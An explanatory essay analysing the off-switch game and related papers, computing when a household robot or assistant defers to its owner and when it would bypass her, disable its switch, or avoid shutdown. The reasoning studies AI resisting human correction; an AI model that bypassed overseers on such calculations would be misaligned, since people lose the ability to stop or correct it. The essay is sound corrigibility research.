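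The two recommendations differ partly because Freedman and colleagues found large assumed sets helpful, on average, when the person could choose the best option, while Jonnavittula and Losey's worst case arises when she can't. Someone rushing to an off-switch may well have no better option, which favours a smaller set. But if the robot assumes that pressing was the only thing she could do, the formula gives a press a probability of 1 under every reward function, so the robot learns nothing from it. That is harmful here because the robot goes on expecting +4 from clearing the room, just as a fixed-reward agent would.

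### Means and ends

A robot may know what options a person had and still misunderstand why she chose the one she did. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

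Similarly, the household robot's owner may press the switch because she wants to search the pile for her passport before the robot clears it. If the robot learns to value an untouched pile for its own sake, it will leave the room cluttered after she has found the passport. Jeon and colleagues' grounding makes this mistake less likely if the paths it compares are long enough to include the search. If the paths end before the search, the robot can explain her press only by assuming that she likes the pile where it is.

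Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous in a simple environment. The agent waits in a state worth 0, passes through a stepping stone worth −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward before returning to the waiting state. If the goal is worth 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average, repeating this cycle earns about 1 per step. But if the learned reward function wrongly scores the stepping stone at +5, staying there appears to earn 5 per step, so the agent never goes on to the goal and really earns −1 per step.

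A common method of learning from comparisons can produce this error. It assumes that people judge two short clips only by the rewards within them, but people also consider what each clip will lead to. Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there without completing the level.

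They also suggest that this error could lead an agent to avoid shutdown. If people want the agent to shut down, steps towards shutdown help bring that about, and a reward function learned from people's choices may score those steps highly. The agent could then keep preparing to shut down without ever doing so. This is a hypothetical case that they haven't tested, and it requires steps that the agent can repeat indefinitely, so it wouldn't arise if a single press cut the power.

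## The off-switch game and the case for leaving the switch alone

A robot that can learn from its owner pressing the off-switch must first decide whether to let her press it. If it disables the switch, it loses the evidence a press would have given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to study this decision. They proved that the robot does best to leave the switch alone if its owner chooses well and the robot is unsure whether its action would be good for her.

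### Moves and payoffs

The players are a human and a robot. The robot can take one action, such as clearing the room of papers. The action is worth *U* to the human, and having the robot off is worth 0. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability for each value *U* might have. Both players' payoff is the human's utility.

The robot moves first, by deferring, bypassing her or switching itself off. Her choice matters only if it defers.

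| Robot's move | Payoff if the human chooses to press | Payoff if she chooses not to |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | *U* |
| Bypass | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human cannot write down her utility function correctly, so she can't solve the problem by giving that function to the robot. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the model fits any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human, with or without an off-switch. For example, an assistant that drafts an email and waits for approval before sending it is in the same position as the household robot.

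The robot's incentive to defer is the value of deferring minus the value of its better alternative:

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

E[…] is an expected value under the robot's beliefs, and π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when it is worth *U*. The robot defers if Δ is positive. If Δ is negative, it acts when E[*U*] is positive and switches itself off when E[*U*] is negative. The fixed-reward robot from earlier sections assumes π(*U*) is the same number *p* for every *U*, so its Δ could never be positive.

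### Why deferring to a good chooser is never worse

Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is about a human who allows the action if *U* is 0 or more and presses the switch if *U* is negative. Δ is then never negative, whatever the robot believes, and it is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*.

The proof compares the robot's moves case by case:

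- If *U* is positive, the human lets the action go ahead. Deferring and bypassing both yield *U*, and switching off yields only 0.
- If *U* is negative, she presses. Deferring and switching off both yield 0, and bypassing yields *U*, which is less.
- If *U* is 0, all three moves yield 0.

Deferring is at least as good as each alternative in every case, so it is at least as good on average, whatever the probabilities. If the robot thinks both signs are possible, deferring is better than bypassing in some cases and better than switching off in others. Deferring then has a higher average than either alternative, so Δ is positive.

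In the standard example, a perfect owner presses only when the papers include something she needs. Deferring is therefore worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8,

compared with 4 for bypassing her and 0 for switching off, so Δ is 4. The robot doesn't need to doubt its plan very much. If it is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, bypassing is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9, so it still leaves the switch alone.

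The theorem rests on five premises:

- The robot's payoff is the owner's utility. The robot whose own reward counts her love letters as rubbish doesn't meet this premise.
- The robot is really uncertain whether the action is better than being off. Without this uncertainty, deferring can only tie with the best alternative.
- The owner knows what the action is worth and chooses accordingly, which real people do only some of the time.
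- Asking her is free. It takes no time, doesn't annoy her and doesn't change what she wants.
- There is one action and one decision, so the robot can't lose later opportunities by being switched off or use what it learns on another occasion.

The game assumes that the robot and its owner share a payoff, so it doesn't show how to build such a robot or how to check whether a robot that appears to share the payoff really does. But the theorem adds to the premise that the robot wants what is good for its owner. A robot could want that and still believe that it serves her best by getting on with the job, and the theorem gives conditions under which this belief would be mistaken.

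### The hotel

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the game with an example in which *U* can have many values, and Neth (2025) works through the arithmetic in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything between −40 and 60 to her.

If Rob books without asking, the expected worth is the midpoint of the range, which is 10. If Rob proposes the hotel first, Alice approves whenever it is worth at least 0 to her. This covers 60 of the 100 points in the range, so she approves with probability 0.6. The average worth of the bookings she approves is the midpoint between 0 and 60, which is 30. Deferring is therefore worth

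0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18,

and Δ is 8.

Neth then makes Rob more confident by moving the range to between −10 and 90. Booking outright is now worth 40. Alice approves with probability 0.9, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average, so deferring is worth 40.5. Rob still does better by asking, but Δ has fallen from 8 to 0.5. The theorem guarantees only that Δ is above 0, and if asking Alice lowered her payoff by even 1, Rob would do better to book outright.

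### How much uncertainty helps

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the incentive Δ for a robot whose belief about *U* is a bell curve and whose human chooses perfectly. Δ grows as the curve gets wider. It shrinks as the curve's average moves away from 0 in either direction, because the robot then has a clearer idea of what to do without asking.

The household robot behaves the same way. Changing the two possible values of clearing to +100 and −380, which keeps the average at 4, made no difference to the fixed-reward robot. A choice-informed robot with a perfect owner would value deferring at 0.8 × 100 = 80. Its incentive to leave the switch working, Δ, therefore rises from 4 to 76, a nineteenfold increase that matches the increase in the harm from a mistake.

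With the original values of +10 and −20, Δ is highest when the probability that the papers are rubbish is two thirds. Clearing the room is then worth 0 on average, the same as switching off, and Δ is about 6.7. If the probability falls to one half, clearing is worth −5 on average, and a robot that couldn't ask would switch itself off. Deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot stays on and asks. The game therefore also gives the robot a reason not to switch itself off, which a shutdown-seeking AI lacks.

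Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants can't choose a good action to propose. Suppose the robot can offer to clear only one of two rooms. The papers in the study are rubbish with probability 0.8 and those in the attic with probability 0.5. A robot with these beliefs proposes the study, which is worth 8 to a perfect owner. If its designer instead makes it believe both probabilities are 0.5, its Δ for the study rises from 4 to 5, but it no longer has a reason to prefer the study. If it picks at random, the owner gets an average of (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5.

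Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal about the human's preferences. The human did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the signal warranted. The loss from extra uncertainty was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. This is discouraging for using the method on a general-purpose assistant.

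### Expecting to agree with a press

The case-by-case proof works only for a perfect human, but a short calculation shows what the robot should do however the human makes her choices.

The expected worth of bypassing her has two parts, one from the cases where she would have pressed and one from the cases where she wouldn't:

E[*U*] = P(press) × E[*U* | press] + P(no press) × E[*U* | no press]

Here E[*U* | press] is the expected worth of the action given that she chooses to press. If the robot defers, a press replaces the worth of the action with 0, so only the second part remains. Subtracting the value of bypassing from the value of deferring gives

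value of deferring − value of bypassing = −P(press) × E[*U* | press].

Deferring is better than bypassing exactly when E[*U* | press] is negative, which means that the robot, on learning that the human had pressed, would agree that stopping was best. Deferring is better than switching off by P(no press) × E[*U* | no press], so the robot must also expect to agree with her when she lets it continue. Δ is the smaller of deferring's advantages over the two alternatives. This rearranges the formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give, and it assumes only that the human has some probability of pressing at each value of *U*.

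The table applies it to the standard example, in which bypassing is always worth 4. A higher β means the owner picks the better option more reliably.

| Who presses, and when | Chance of a press | Expected worth of clearing, given a press | Value of deferring | Deferring minus bypassing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect owner | 20% | −20 | 8 | +4 |
| Owner with β = 0.1 | 39% | −3.5 | 5.4 | +1.4 |
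| Owner with β = 0.02 | 48% | +2.5 | 2.8 | −1.2 |
| Child who likes the button | 20% | +4 | 3.2 | −0.8 |

The perfect owner and the child press equally often, but deferring is worth 8 with the owner and 3.2 with the child. Each of the owner's presses prevents a loss of 20. The child's presses stop an action worth 4 on average, so the robot loses an average of 4 with each press. An owner with β = 0.1 presses almost twice as often as the child, and about half of her presses stop a useful clearance, but the robot still does better by leaving the switch working.

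*The Oversight Game* (2025), which models when an AI agent should seek human oversight, summarises the earlier work by saying that an agent permits intervention only if it is uncertain about its utility function and treats the human's action as evidence about it. The row for β = 0.02 shows that these two conditions aren't sufficient. That robot is uncertain and treats a press as evidence, lowering its estimate of the value of clearing from 4 to 2.5. The estimate is still above 0, so the robot does better by preventing the press.

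Wängberg and colleagues express the condition in terms of how confident the agent is that it will make the right decision and how confident it is that the human will. They model the game as non-cooperative because even an agent that wants only what is good for the human may think she is a poor judge of it and refuse to let her decide.

### An agent that is already certain

Corollary 1 in the off-switch paper is about a robot that has no uncertainty left. Suppose it is sure that the action is worth a particular amount, *u*, and write π for the probability that the human lets it go ahead. The general formula becomes

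Δ = π*u* − max{*u*, 0}.

If *u* is positive, this is −(1 − π)*u*, where 1 − π is the chance that she mistakenly presses the switch and *u* is the utility lost if she does. If *u* is negative, it is π*u*, where π is the chance that she wrongly lets the action go ahead and |*u*| is the harm. Neither can be above 0, and each equals 0 only if she is sure to make the right choice. So unless *u* is exactly 0, a robot that is certain of *u* has an incentive to bypass the human or switch itself off whenever she might make a mistake. If she is sure to choose correctly, it is indifferent between deferring to her and making the choice itself.

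The formula printed with the corollary appears to swap the cases for positive and negative *u*. Under the printed version, Δ could never be negative, so a robot certain of *u* would be willing to defer to anyone. The corollary itself does follow from the general formula.

If the robot is sure that the papers are rubbish and there is a 1% chance that the owner presses by mistake, deferring is worth 9.9 and bypassing is worth 10. The robot bypasses her to gain 0.1. This is sensible if its certainty is justified, but if the certainty comes from a design mistake, the owner cannot use her switch when she needs it.

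A robot can know a person's values exactly and still be uncertain about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the person may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't, such as that her passport is in the pile, so the robot can still have a reason to defer to her.

The robot might also become certain by some means other than her choice. In the game, her choice is the only source of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name as an important limitation. Suppose the household robot could read the papers itself, clear them only if they were rubbish, and so get an average of 8. With an owner whose β is 0.1, deferring is worth only 5.4. The robot might therefore disable its switch, read the papers and then decide. With a perfect owner it would gain nothing, because deferring already brings the best result in every case.

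### Free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare Theorem 1 to a general result about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good's theorem applies to someone who chooses the action with the highest expected utility, is certain to update by Bayes' rule and can learn something at no cost. Such a person never expects to do worse by learning it before choosing. In symbols,

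Σ P(*E*) × max E[*f* | *E*] ≥ max E[*f*],

where *f* is an action, each *E* is one thing the person might learn, and the sum runs over all of them. On the left, the person learns *E* and then picks the best action in light of it. On the right, the person picks now.

The inequality holds because the action that looks best now is still available after learning. Whichever action looks best after learning must therefore be at least as good by the person's new beliefs, and this remains true on average over everything the person might learn.

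The robot can infer the sign of *U* from a perfect owner's choice, and the sign is all it needs to decide between clearing the room and stopping. If it could hear her choice and then decide for itself, it would always do what she chose, so this option is worth 8, the same as deferring.

Neth points out that deferring to the human can be worth less to the robot than learning her choice and staying free to act. A robot that defers gives up some of its options, since it can't carry on after she tells it to stop. With β = 0.02, a robot that only had to listen would clear the room whatever she chose, which is worth 4. That is no worse than acting at once, as Good's theorem requires. Deferring is worth only 2.8, because she can enforce her choice.

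So Good's theorem gives the robot a reason to listen to its owner, but it gives the robot a reason to keep the switch working only if the robot would follow her choice anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the two results exactly analogous. That is right for the perfect human of Theorem 1, but the comparison can make the argument look more general than it is. Neth also doubts that real agents would meet Good's conditions and argues that signals from people can mislead.

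### Learning from a press without planning on it

A robot may disable its off-switch even if a press would lead it to prefer stopping. Suppose two robots differ only in how they plan, and both serve an owner with β = 0.1. If she pressed the switch, each would lower its estimate of the value of clearing from +4 to −3.5 and would then prefer to stop.

The first robot's plans take into account what a press would tell it. The owner lets a useful clearance go ahead 73% of the time and a harmful one 12% of the time, so this robot values deferring at

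0.8 × 0.73 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.12 × (−20) = 5.4.

This is more than 4, so it leaves the switch alone.

The other robot plans with its current estimate, on which clearing is worth 4 whether or not she presses. It correctly predicts a 39% chance of a press, but counts every press as the loss of something worth 4. It therefore values deferring at

0.61 × 4 = 2.4,

and bypasses her. If she had been able to press, this robot would have changed its mind and agreed with her. Its method of learning is sound, but it prevents the event it would have learned from.

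Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, explained the general problem on the podcast TalkRL while discussing *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper he co-wrote. In reward learning, one module works out what people want and a separate module acts on the answer. In assistance, a single policy does both, so its plans can depend on what it expects to learn later.

In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and out of reach. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistance policy can plan to make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask which filling she wants and then add it. A system with separate modules can't form this plan, because its planning module can't use an answer the learning module doesn't have yet. Leaving an off-switch working is a similar plan.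 There, the robot prepares to clear the room but waits for the owner's response before the final decision is made.

In the formal version of reward learning that Shah describes, the system finishes learning before it starts to act. It may pass a full range of possible reward functions to the planning module, but that module maximises their average. The system learns nothing if someone presses the off-switch at that stage, so it behaves like the fixed-reward robot. If the learning module kept running, the robot would stop after a press, but this alone wouldn't make it leave the switch working, as the value of 2.4 shows.

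Shah describes two further advantages of assistance. A robot that learns first may ask about everything that could matter to its owner, including where she would like to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. A robot that learns while it plans can ask only questions that affect what it is likely to do. It can also learn from watching her while it works. When it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl at once. In the off-switch game, a robot that asks only relevant questions needs to find out whether the action it is considering is better than stopping, but doesn't need a complete account of her values.

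The distinction is about how a system behaves, which Shah separates from how developers train it. Developers could use human feedback to train either kind of system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training AI assistants, they first fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train the assistant to score highly on it. Reward learning has the same two stages, but that doesn't prove that the resulting assistant plans like the robot that bypasses its owner.

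*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that assistance games avoid some drawbacks of RLHF, including incentives to deceive the user, because the assistant treats the user as another player whose goal it can't observe. Assistance games are hard to compute, however, because planning for future evidence means considering what the person might do, what each response would reveal and how the best plan would then change. The household robot can do this in one line of arithmetic because it has one action and two possible values of *U*. For larger problems, *AssistanceZero* describes the decision problem as intractable, and researchers had previously explored assistance games only in simple settings.

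Their method worked in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, according to *The Oversight Game*. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, have since given the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. There, the human observes a state of the world that is hidden from the assistant, which can learn about it only from her actions. Both results make it more plausible that developers could build an agent that plans around what people will tell it, though neither tests whether such an agent would leave an off-switch alone.

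## Human mistakes and misread signals

The case for leaving the off-switch alone depends on the owner pressing it when the robot's action would be bad for her and letting the action go ahead when it would be good. A real owner sometimes gets tired, hurries or misjudges, and the robot can mishear her. A choice-informed robot can allow for some mistakes and still do best by deferring to her, but above a certain error rate it does better by bypassing her.

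### How many mistakes the robot tolerates

Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether or not she needs the papers. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 + 0.2 × ε × (−20) = 8 − 12ε.

Bypassing her is worth 4, so the robot defers if her error rate ε is below one third. Deferring is worth 4.4 if she errs 30% of the time, so the robot leaves the switch alone, but at 40% deferring is worth only 3.2 and the robot bypasses her.

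When the human is wrong 30% of the time, the robot still defers to her, even though clearing the room without asking would be right 80% of the time. It defers because every mistake it makes by clearing loses 20, while most of hers lose 10. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the off-switch game to two probabilities, one that acting is better than being off and one that the human acts rationally. If both kinds of mistake lose the same amount, those probabilities are enough, and whoever is more likely to be right should decide. In the standard example the losses differ, so the robot also needs to know how large they are.

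The same calculation works for other numbers. Let *G* be the contribution of the good cases to the average, here 0.8 × 10 = 8, and *L* the contribution of the bad cases, here 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring is worth *G* − ε(*G* + *L*), bypassing is worth *G* − *L*, and switching off is worth 0. The robot therefore defers if

ε < (the smaller of *G* and *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

This limit is never above one half, the error rate of someone who flips a coin. It depends heavily on how confident the robot is:

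| Probability that the papers are rubbish | Robot's best move if it can't ask | Error rate at which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Switch itself off | 33% |
| 0.67 | Either | 50% |
| 0.8 | Clear the room | 33% |
| 0.9 | Clear the room | 18% |
| 0.99 | Clear the room | 2% |

A robot that is 99% sure its action is good bypasses an owner who errs 3% of the time. Higher stakes can make the robot more willing to defer. With values of +100 and −380 and the original probabilities, *G* is 80 and *L* is 76, so the robot defers to an owner who errs less than 49% of the time.

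### Wrong presses and wrong approvals

An owner may be more prone to one kind of mistake than the other. Let *w* be the probability that she presses when clearing is good, and *a* the probability that she approves when clearing is bad. Deferring is then worth

8 − 8*w* − 4*a*.

Wrong presses account for twice as much expected loss as wrong approvals. A wrong approval loses 20 and a wrong press only 10, but the papers are four times as likely to be rubbish as not, so she has four times as many chances to press wrongly as to approve wrongly.

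The robot defers if 2*w* + *a* is below 1. If the owner never approves wrongly, she can press wrongly almost half the time and the robot will still defer. Wrong approvals make the switch less useful, but only wrong presses give the robot a reason to disable it. If she never presses wrongly, the robot can't gain by bypassing her, even if she approves every harmful clearance, because then she never presses and the switch makes no difference.

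This is a problem for safety because a careful owner who isn't sure about the papers will probably press the off-switch, as stopping seems the safer mistake. If her caution leads her to stop 55% of useful clearances and all the harmful ones, deferring is worth 3.6 and the robot bypasses her.

### When the action could be worth almost anything

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out the incentive for a robot that thinks many values of *U* are possible. Their Theorem 2 assumes that its belief is a bell curve, or normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

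Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(*C*).

The terms have the following meanings:

- σ² is the variance of the robot's belief, which measures how uncertain it is.
- E[π′(*U*)] is the average responsiveness of the human's policy. π′(*U*) is how fast π(*U*), her probability of approving, rises as the action gets better. An average of 0.02 means that one extra unit of worth makes her 2 percentage points more likely to approve.
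- |μ| is the size of the average worth, ignoring its sign. It is how much the robot expects to lose by switching off when acting looks better, or by acting when switching off looks better.
- P(*C*) is the probability of a correction, meaning that she overrides the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, a correction is a press. If μ is negative, it is a decision to let the action go ahead.

The first part of the formula is what the robot gains because her corrections depend on what the action is worth to her. The second part, |μ| × P(*C*), is what it would lose if her corrections were random.

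The proof uses an identity that holds for any normal distribution:

E[*U* × π(*U*)] = μ × E[π(*U*)] + σ² × E[π′(*U*)].

The left side is the value of deferring. If μ is positive, the alternative is to bypass her, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from the right side leaves σ² × E[π′(*U*)] minus μ times the probability of a press, as the theorem states. If μ is negative, the alternative is switching off, and the same reasoning applies. The printed proof sketch swaps the two cases, but the theorem is correct.

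In the standard example the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 12. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives these results:

| Owner | Average responsiveness | σ² × responsiveness | Chance of a press | \|μ\| × chance of a press | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.031 | 4.53 | 37% | 1.48 | +3.05 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.019 | 2.74 | 42% | 1.69 | +1.05 |
| β = 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.71 | 48% | 1.92 | −1.21 |
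| Flips a coin | 0 | 0 | 50% | 2.00 | −2.00 |

A perfect owner's probability of approving jumps from 0 to 1 at *U* = 0, so her average responsiveness is the height of the bell curve at 0. Her Δ is 3.05 here, down from 4 in the original example, because harmful clearances are more common but much milder under the bell curve.

Uncertainty and human reliability can't fully replace each other because the formula multiplies variance by the owner's responsiveness. With the owner whose β is 0.02, the robot would break even on deferring if the standard deviation rose from 12 to about 20. But no amount of uncertainty makes it worth deferring to an owner who decides by coin flip, and deferring would be worse still if the owner became less likely to approve as actions got better.

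Predictable behavior can lower responsiveness, just as randomness can. For an owner who follows the Boltzmann model, average responsiveness is β times the average of π(*U*) × (1 − π(*U*)), which is close to 0 if she is almost certain to press no matter what the robot proposes. The robot can then almost always predict her presses, so it learns very little from them.

### Beliefs and mistakes of other shapes

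Wängberg and colleagues drop the assumptions that beliefs form a bell curve and that mistakes follow the Boltzmann model, since neither has to hold in reality. Game theory normally requires rational players, so they represent a human who makes mistakes as a rational player with random goals. With some probability she maximises her own utility, and otherwise she maximises its negative, which makes her pick the worse of her two options.

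They then group the possibilities into four cases, according to whether the action is good or bad and whether she chooses rightly or wrongly. When she chooses rightly, she and the robot want the same outcome. When she chooses wrongly, they are opponents in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Five statistics then determine what the robot should do:

| Statistic | Value in the standard example |
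|---|---|
| Probability that the action is good | 0.8 |
| Average worth if it is good | +10 |
| Average worth if it is bad | −20 |
| Probability that she chooses rightly if it is good | 1 − *w* |
| Probability that she chooses rightly if it is bad | 1 − *a* |

To find the value of deferring, the robot multiplies the probability of a good action by its average worth and by the chance that she approves it, then adds the corresponding product for bad actions. This again gives 8 − 8*w* − 4*a*. The correct formula is in the last line of the theorem's proof, because the displayed theorem and its corollary contain errors. As printed, the corollary implies that no robot ever gains by bypassing a human.

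Wängberg and colleagues say that these five statistics are enough for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, which seems too strong. Suppose a useful clearance is equally likely to be worth +1 or +19, still +10 on average, and the owner stops every harmful clearance but also half the useful ones. Deferring is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 19 = 7.6 if the useful ones she stops are those worth +1, but only 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4 if they are those worth +19. The robot should defer in the first case and bypass her in the second, yet the five statistics are the same in both. They are enough only if, among good actions and among bad ones, her chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much is at stake.

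### Learning her preferences before the game

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that someone who minimises her own utility is an odd model of a person who makes mistakes, and that the robot in that model never learns what she likes. In their version, she first sends the robot a message made up of her choices between pairs of options, which in their example are amounts of butter in a risotto. The robot uses these choices to estimate how much she would like any amount, and then has a new recipe to propose. It can cook the new recipe at once, keep to the one she knows, or let her decide.

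Two models describe the human's mistakes. In the first, random noise affects how good each option seems to her, and she picks the one that seems better. She chooses almost at random when the options are close in utility and almost always correctly when they are far apart. In the second, she can't tell two options apart if their difference in utility is below some limit, and she then declines to pick one. If the robot defers to her and she doesn't pick, the result is a pair of possible payoffs, both slightly reduced as a penalty for indecision. The robot therefore needs a rule for comparing a pair of payoffs with a single one. A cautious rule uses the lower of the two, and a lenient rule uses the higher.

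Under both models, the robot has no reason to bypass a perfectly rational human. If she makes mistakes, the robot's uncertainty about her utility is necessary but not sufficient to give it a reason to defer, as in the original game. A robot without this uncertainty always loses by deferring to the noisy chooser, but in the other model it loses only when the human can't tell the options apart.

Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they generated a random utility function, drew 30 noisy choices from it and calculated the robot's best move using four estimation methods. Three methods kept a probability distribution over the human's utility, while the fourth kept only the most probable estimate, as an ordinary neural network would. The robot that used this single estimate never deferred, while the other three made similar decisions to one another.

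The result for the single estimate follows from the theorem, so the simulation is not independent evidence for it, but it does illustrate a practical danger. The robot with the single estimate learned from the same 30 noisy choices as the others and may be just as wrong, but it cannot represent its uncertainty. The similar results for the other three robots are more encouraging, because a rough account of uncertainty appears to be nearly as good as an exact calculation, which takes a lot of computing power. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't estimate people's utility with models that give no measure of uncertainty.

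Some apparent mistakes may come from the way designers collect people's choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers a person who finds two options incomparable but has to choose one. She may choose differently on different days, and a robot that assumes she can always rank her options will treat the reversal as an error. For example, if the household robot's owner can't rank a tidy room against a box of old letters, the robot may conclude that she is unreliable and give less weight to her pressing the off-switch, although she has made no mistake.

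### Agents that refuse free information

So far, the robot has had a reason to bypass the owner only if it would disagree with her decision to press the off-switch. Neth argues that some agents would avoid learning the owner's decision even if they would act on it. Good's theorem assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule, and Neth doubts that real agents will meet either condition.

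An agent might be averse to risk in a way that expected utility doesn't allow. In risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended, an agent starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Squaring the probability makes the agent cautious, because every uncertain improvement then counts for less.

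Suppose the household robot weighs outcomes this way and its owner errs 40% of the time. If it listens to her, it will clear the room when she approves and stop when she presses. It then has a 92% chance of an outcome of at least 0 and a 48% chance of +10, so it values listening at

−20 + 0.92² × 20 + 0.48² × 10 = −0.8.

Switching itself off at once is worth 0, so it does that without waiting for her answer.

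This refusal is harmless, but the same weighting can lead the robot to bypass her. If the robot is 90% sure that the papers are rubbish and she errs 25% of the time, it values clearing the room immediately at 4.3 and listening first at 3.6. It would stop if it heard her press the off-switch, but it prefers not to listen. As Neth explains, such agents give special weight to the chance that evidence will mislead them.

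Aversion to ambiguity can have a similar effect. An agent may have too little information to settle on one probability, so it works with a range of them and prefers options whose value doesn't vary much across that range. New evidence can widen the range, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the evidence.

Neth's other doubt is about updating. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, and even approximating it is hard. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably also recognise that it is a physical system whose updating could go wrong. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth (2023) shows that an agent with doubts about its own updating can be rationally required to reject free and relevant information.

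Suppose the household robot's owner never errs, but the robot thinks there is a probability δ that it will misread her answer as its opposite. Listening and then deciding for itself is worth 8 − 12δ, so the robot refuses to listen if δ is above one third. The robot's errors have the same effect here as the owner's errors did earlier.

However, this problem arises only if the robot processes her answer before acting on it. If pressing the switch cuts the power, the robot doesn't have to interpret anything, and deferring is worth 8 whatever δ is. A robot that distrusts its own updating then has a good reason to want a switch that works automatically. Neth notes that a robot that listens and then decides can refuse to defer because it is averse to information, whereas the risk when her decision takes effect automatically is that her signal is wrong.

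### A misheard answer

Neth's second objection applies even to an agent that meets all of Good's conditions. It uses the earlier hotel example, in which Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking outright is worth 40 in expectation, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5.

Suppose her signal is now wrong with probability ε. Rob may mishear "yes" as "no", or Alice may be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. There is a 90% chance that she would like the hotel, and it is then worth 45 on average. There is a 10% chance that she wouldn't, and it is then worth −5 on average. Deferring is therefore worth

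0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 once ε is above about 1.2%, so Rob books without asking. With ε at 2%, a rejection would still mean about an 84% chance that Alice dislikes the hotel. But Rob would lose only 5 on average if she does and gain 45 if she doesn't, so even after a rejection the booking would have an expected worth of +2.8.

The error rate at which Rob stops deferring, just above 1%, depends on the assumption that Alice errs equally often whatever is at stake. That is reasonable if the errors come from a bad phone line, but less reasonable if they come from her own judgement, since people are probably less likely to confuse a wonderful hotel with a bad one than to misjudge a mediocre one. If her mistakes follow the Boltzmann model, Rob continues to defer until she gets about 8% of all such decisions wrong, because most of her mistakes then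 lose little.

Neth observes that with any non-zero rate of misleading signals, Rob will refuse to defer if sufficiently confident that booking is right. This also holds under the Boltzmann model, although Rob would need to be more confident.

Some suggested causes of misleading signals are more convincing than others. Neth mentions that people may mislead an agent for strategic reasons, but Benavoli and colleagues prove that in their game the human's best choice is always to send an honest message, since the robot is trying to give her what she wants. This result may not extend to a robot that serves several people, since each could exaggerate to get more of its help. A human with no reason to lie can also send a misleading signal because she is confused or hard to hear.

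### Whether bypassing is a fault

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. They say it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off-switch. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it well. In terms of Theorem 2, the variance is small and the average responsiveness is close to 0, so Δ is negative. They add that the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning, and that the argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

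The car isn't at fault for ignoring the toddler if its confidence is justified. The example seems easy because we assume the car knows how to drive to the school. If a faulty map made it equally confident, its calculation would look the same, and the toddler still couldn't correct it.

The obvious remedy is to give the switch to someone else, such as a remote operator who can see how the car is driving. The off-switch game has only one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding another to future work. In a game with both people, the car could ignore the toddler and still do best by obeying the operator. Disabling the switch altogether just to stop the toddler from using it would then be a mistake.

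Rob's case is harder. Neth considers the reply that Rob is right not to defer, since Alice's rejection may well be a mistake and she would be much worse off without the hotel, and accepts it if Rob's prior beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to help designers who can't write down a correct reward function, and writing down a correct prior over people's preferences is presumably just as hard. If the robot defers only when its prior is suitable, the designers still have much the same problem. This seems the most serious of Neth's points, because it doesn't depend on unusual decision theories or on exactly how often people err.

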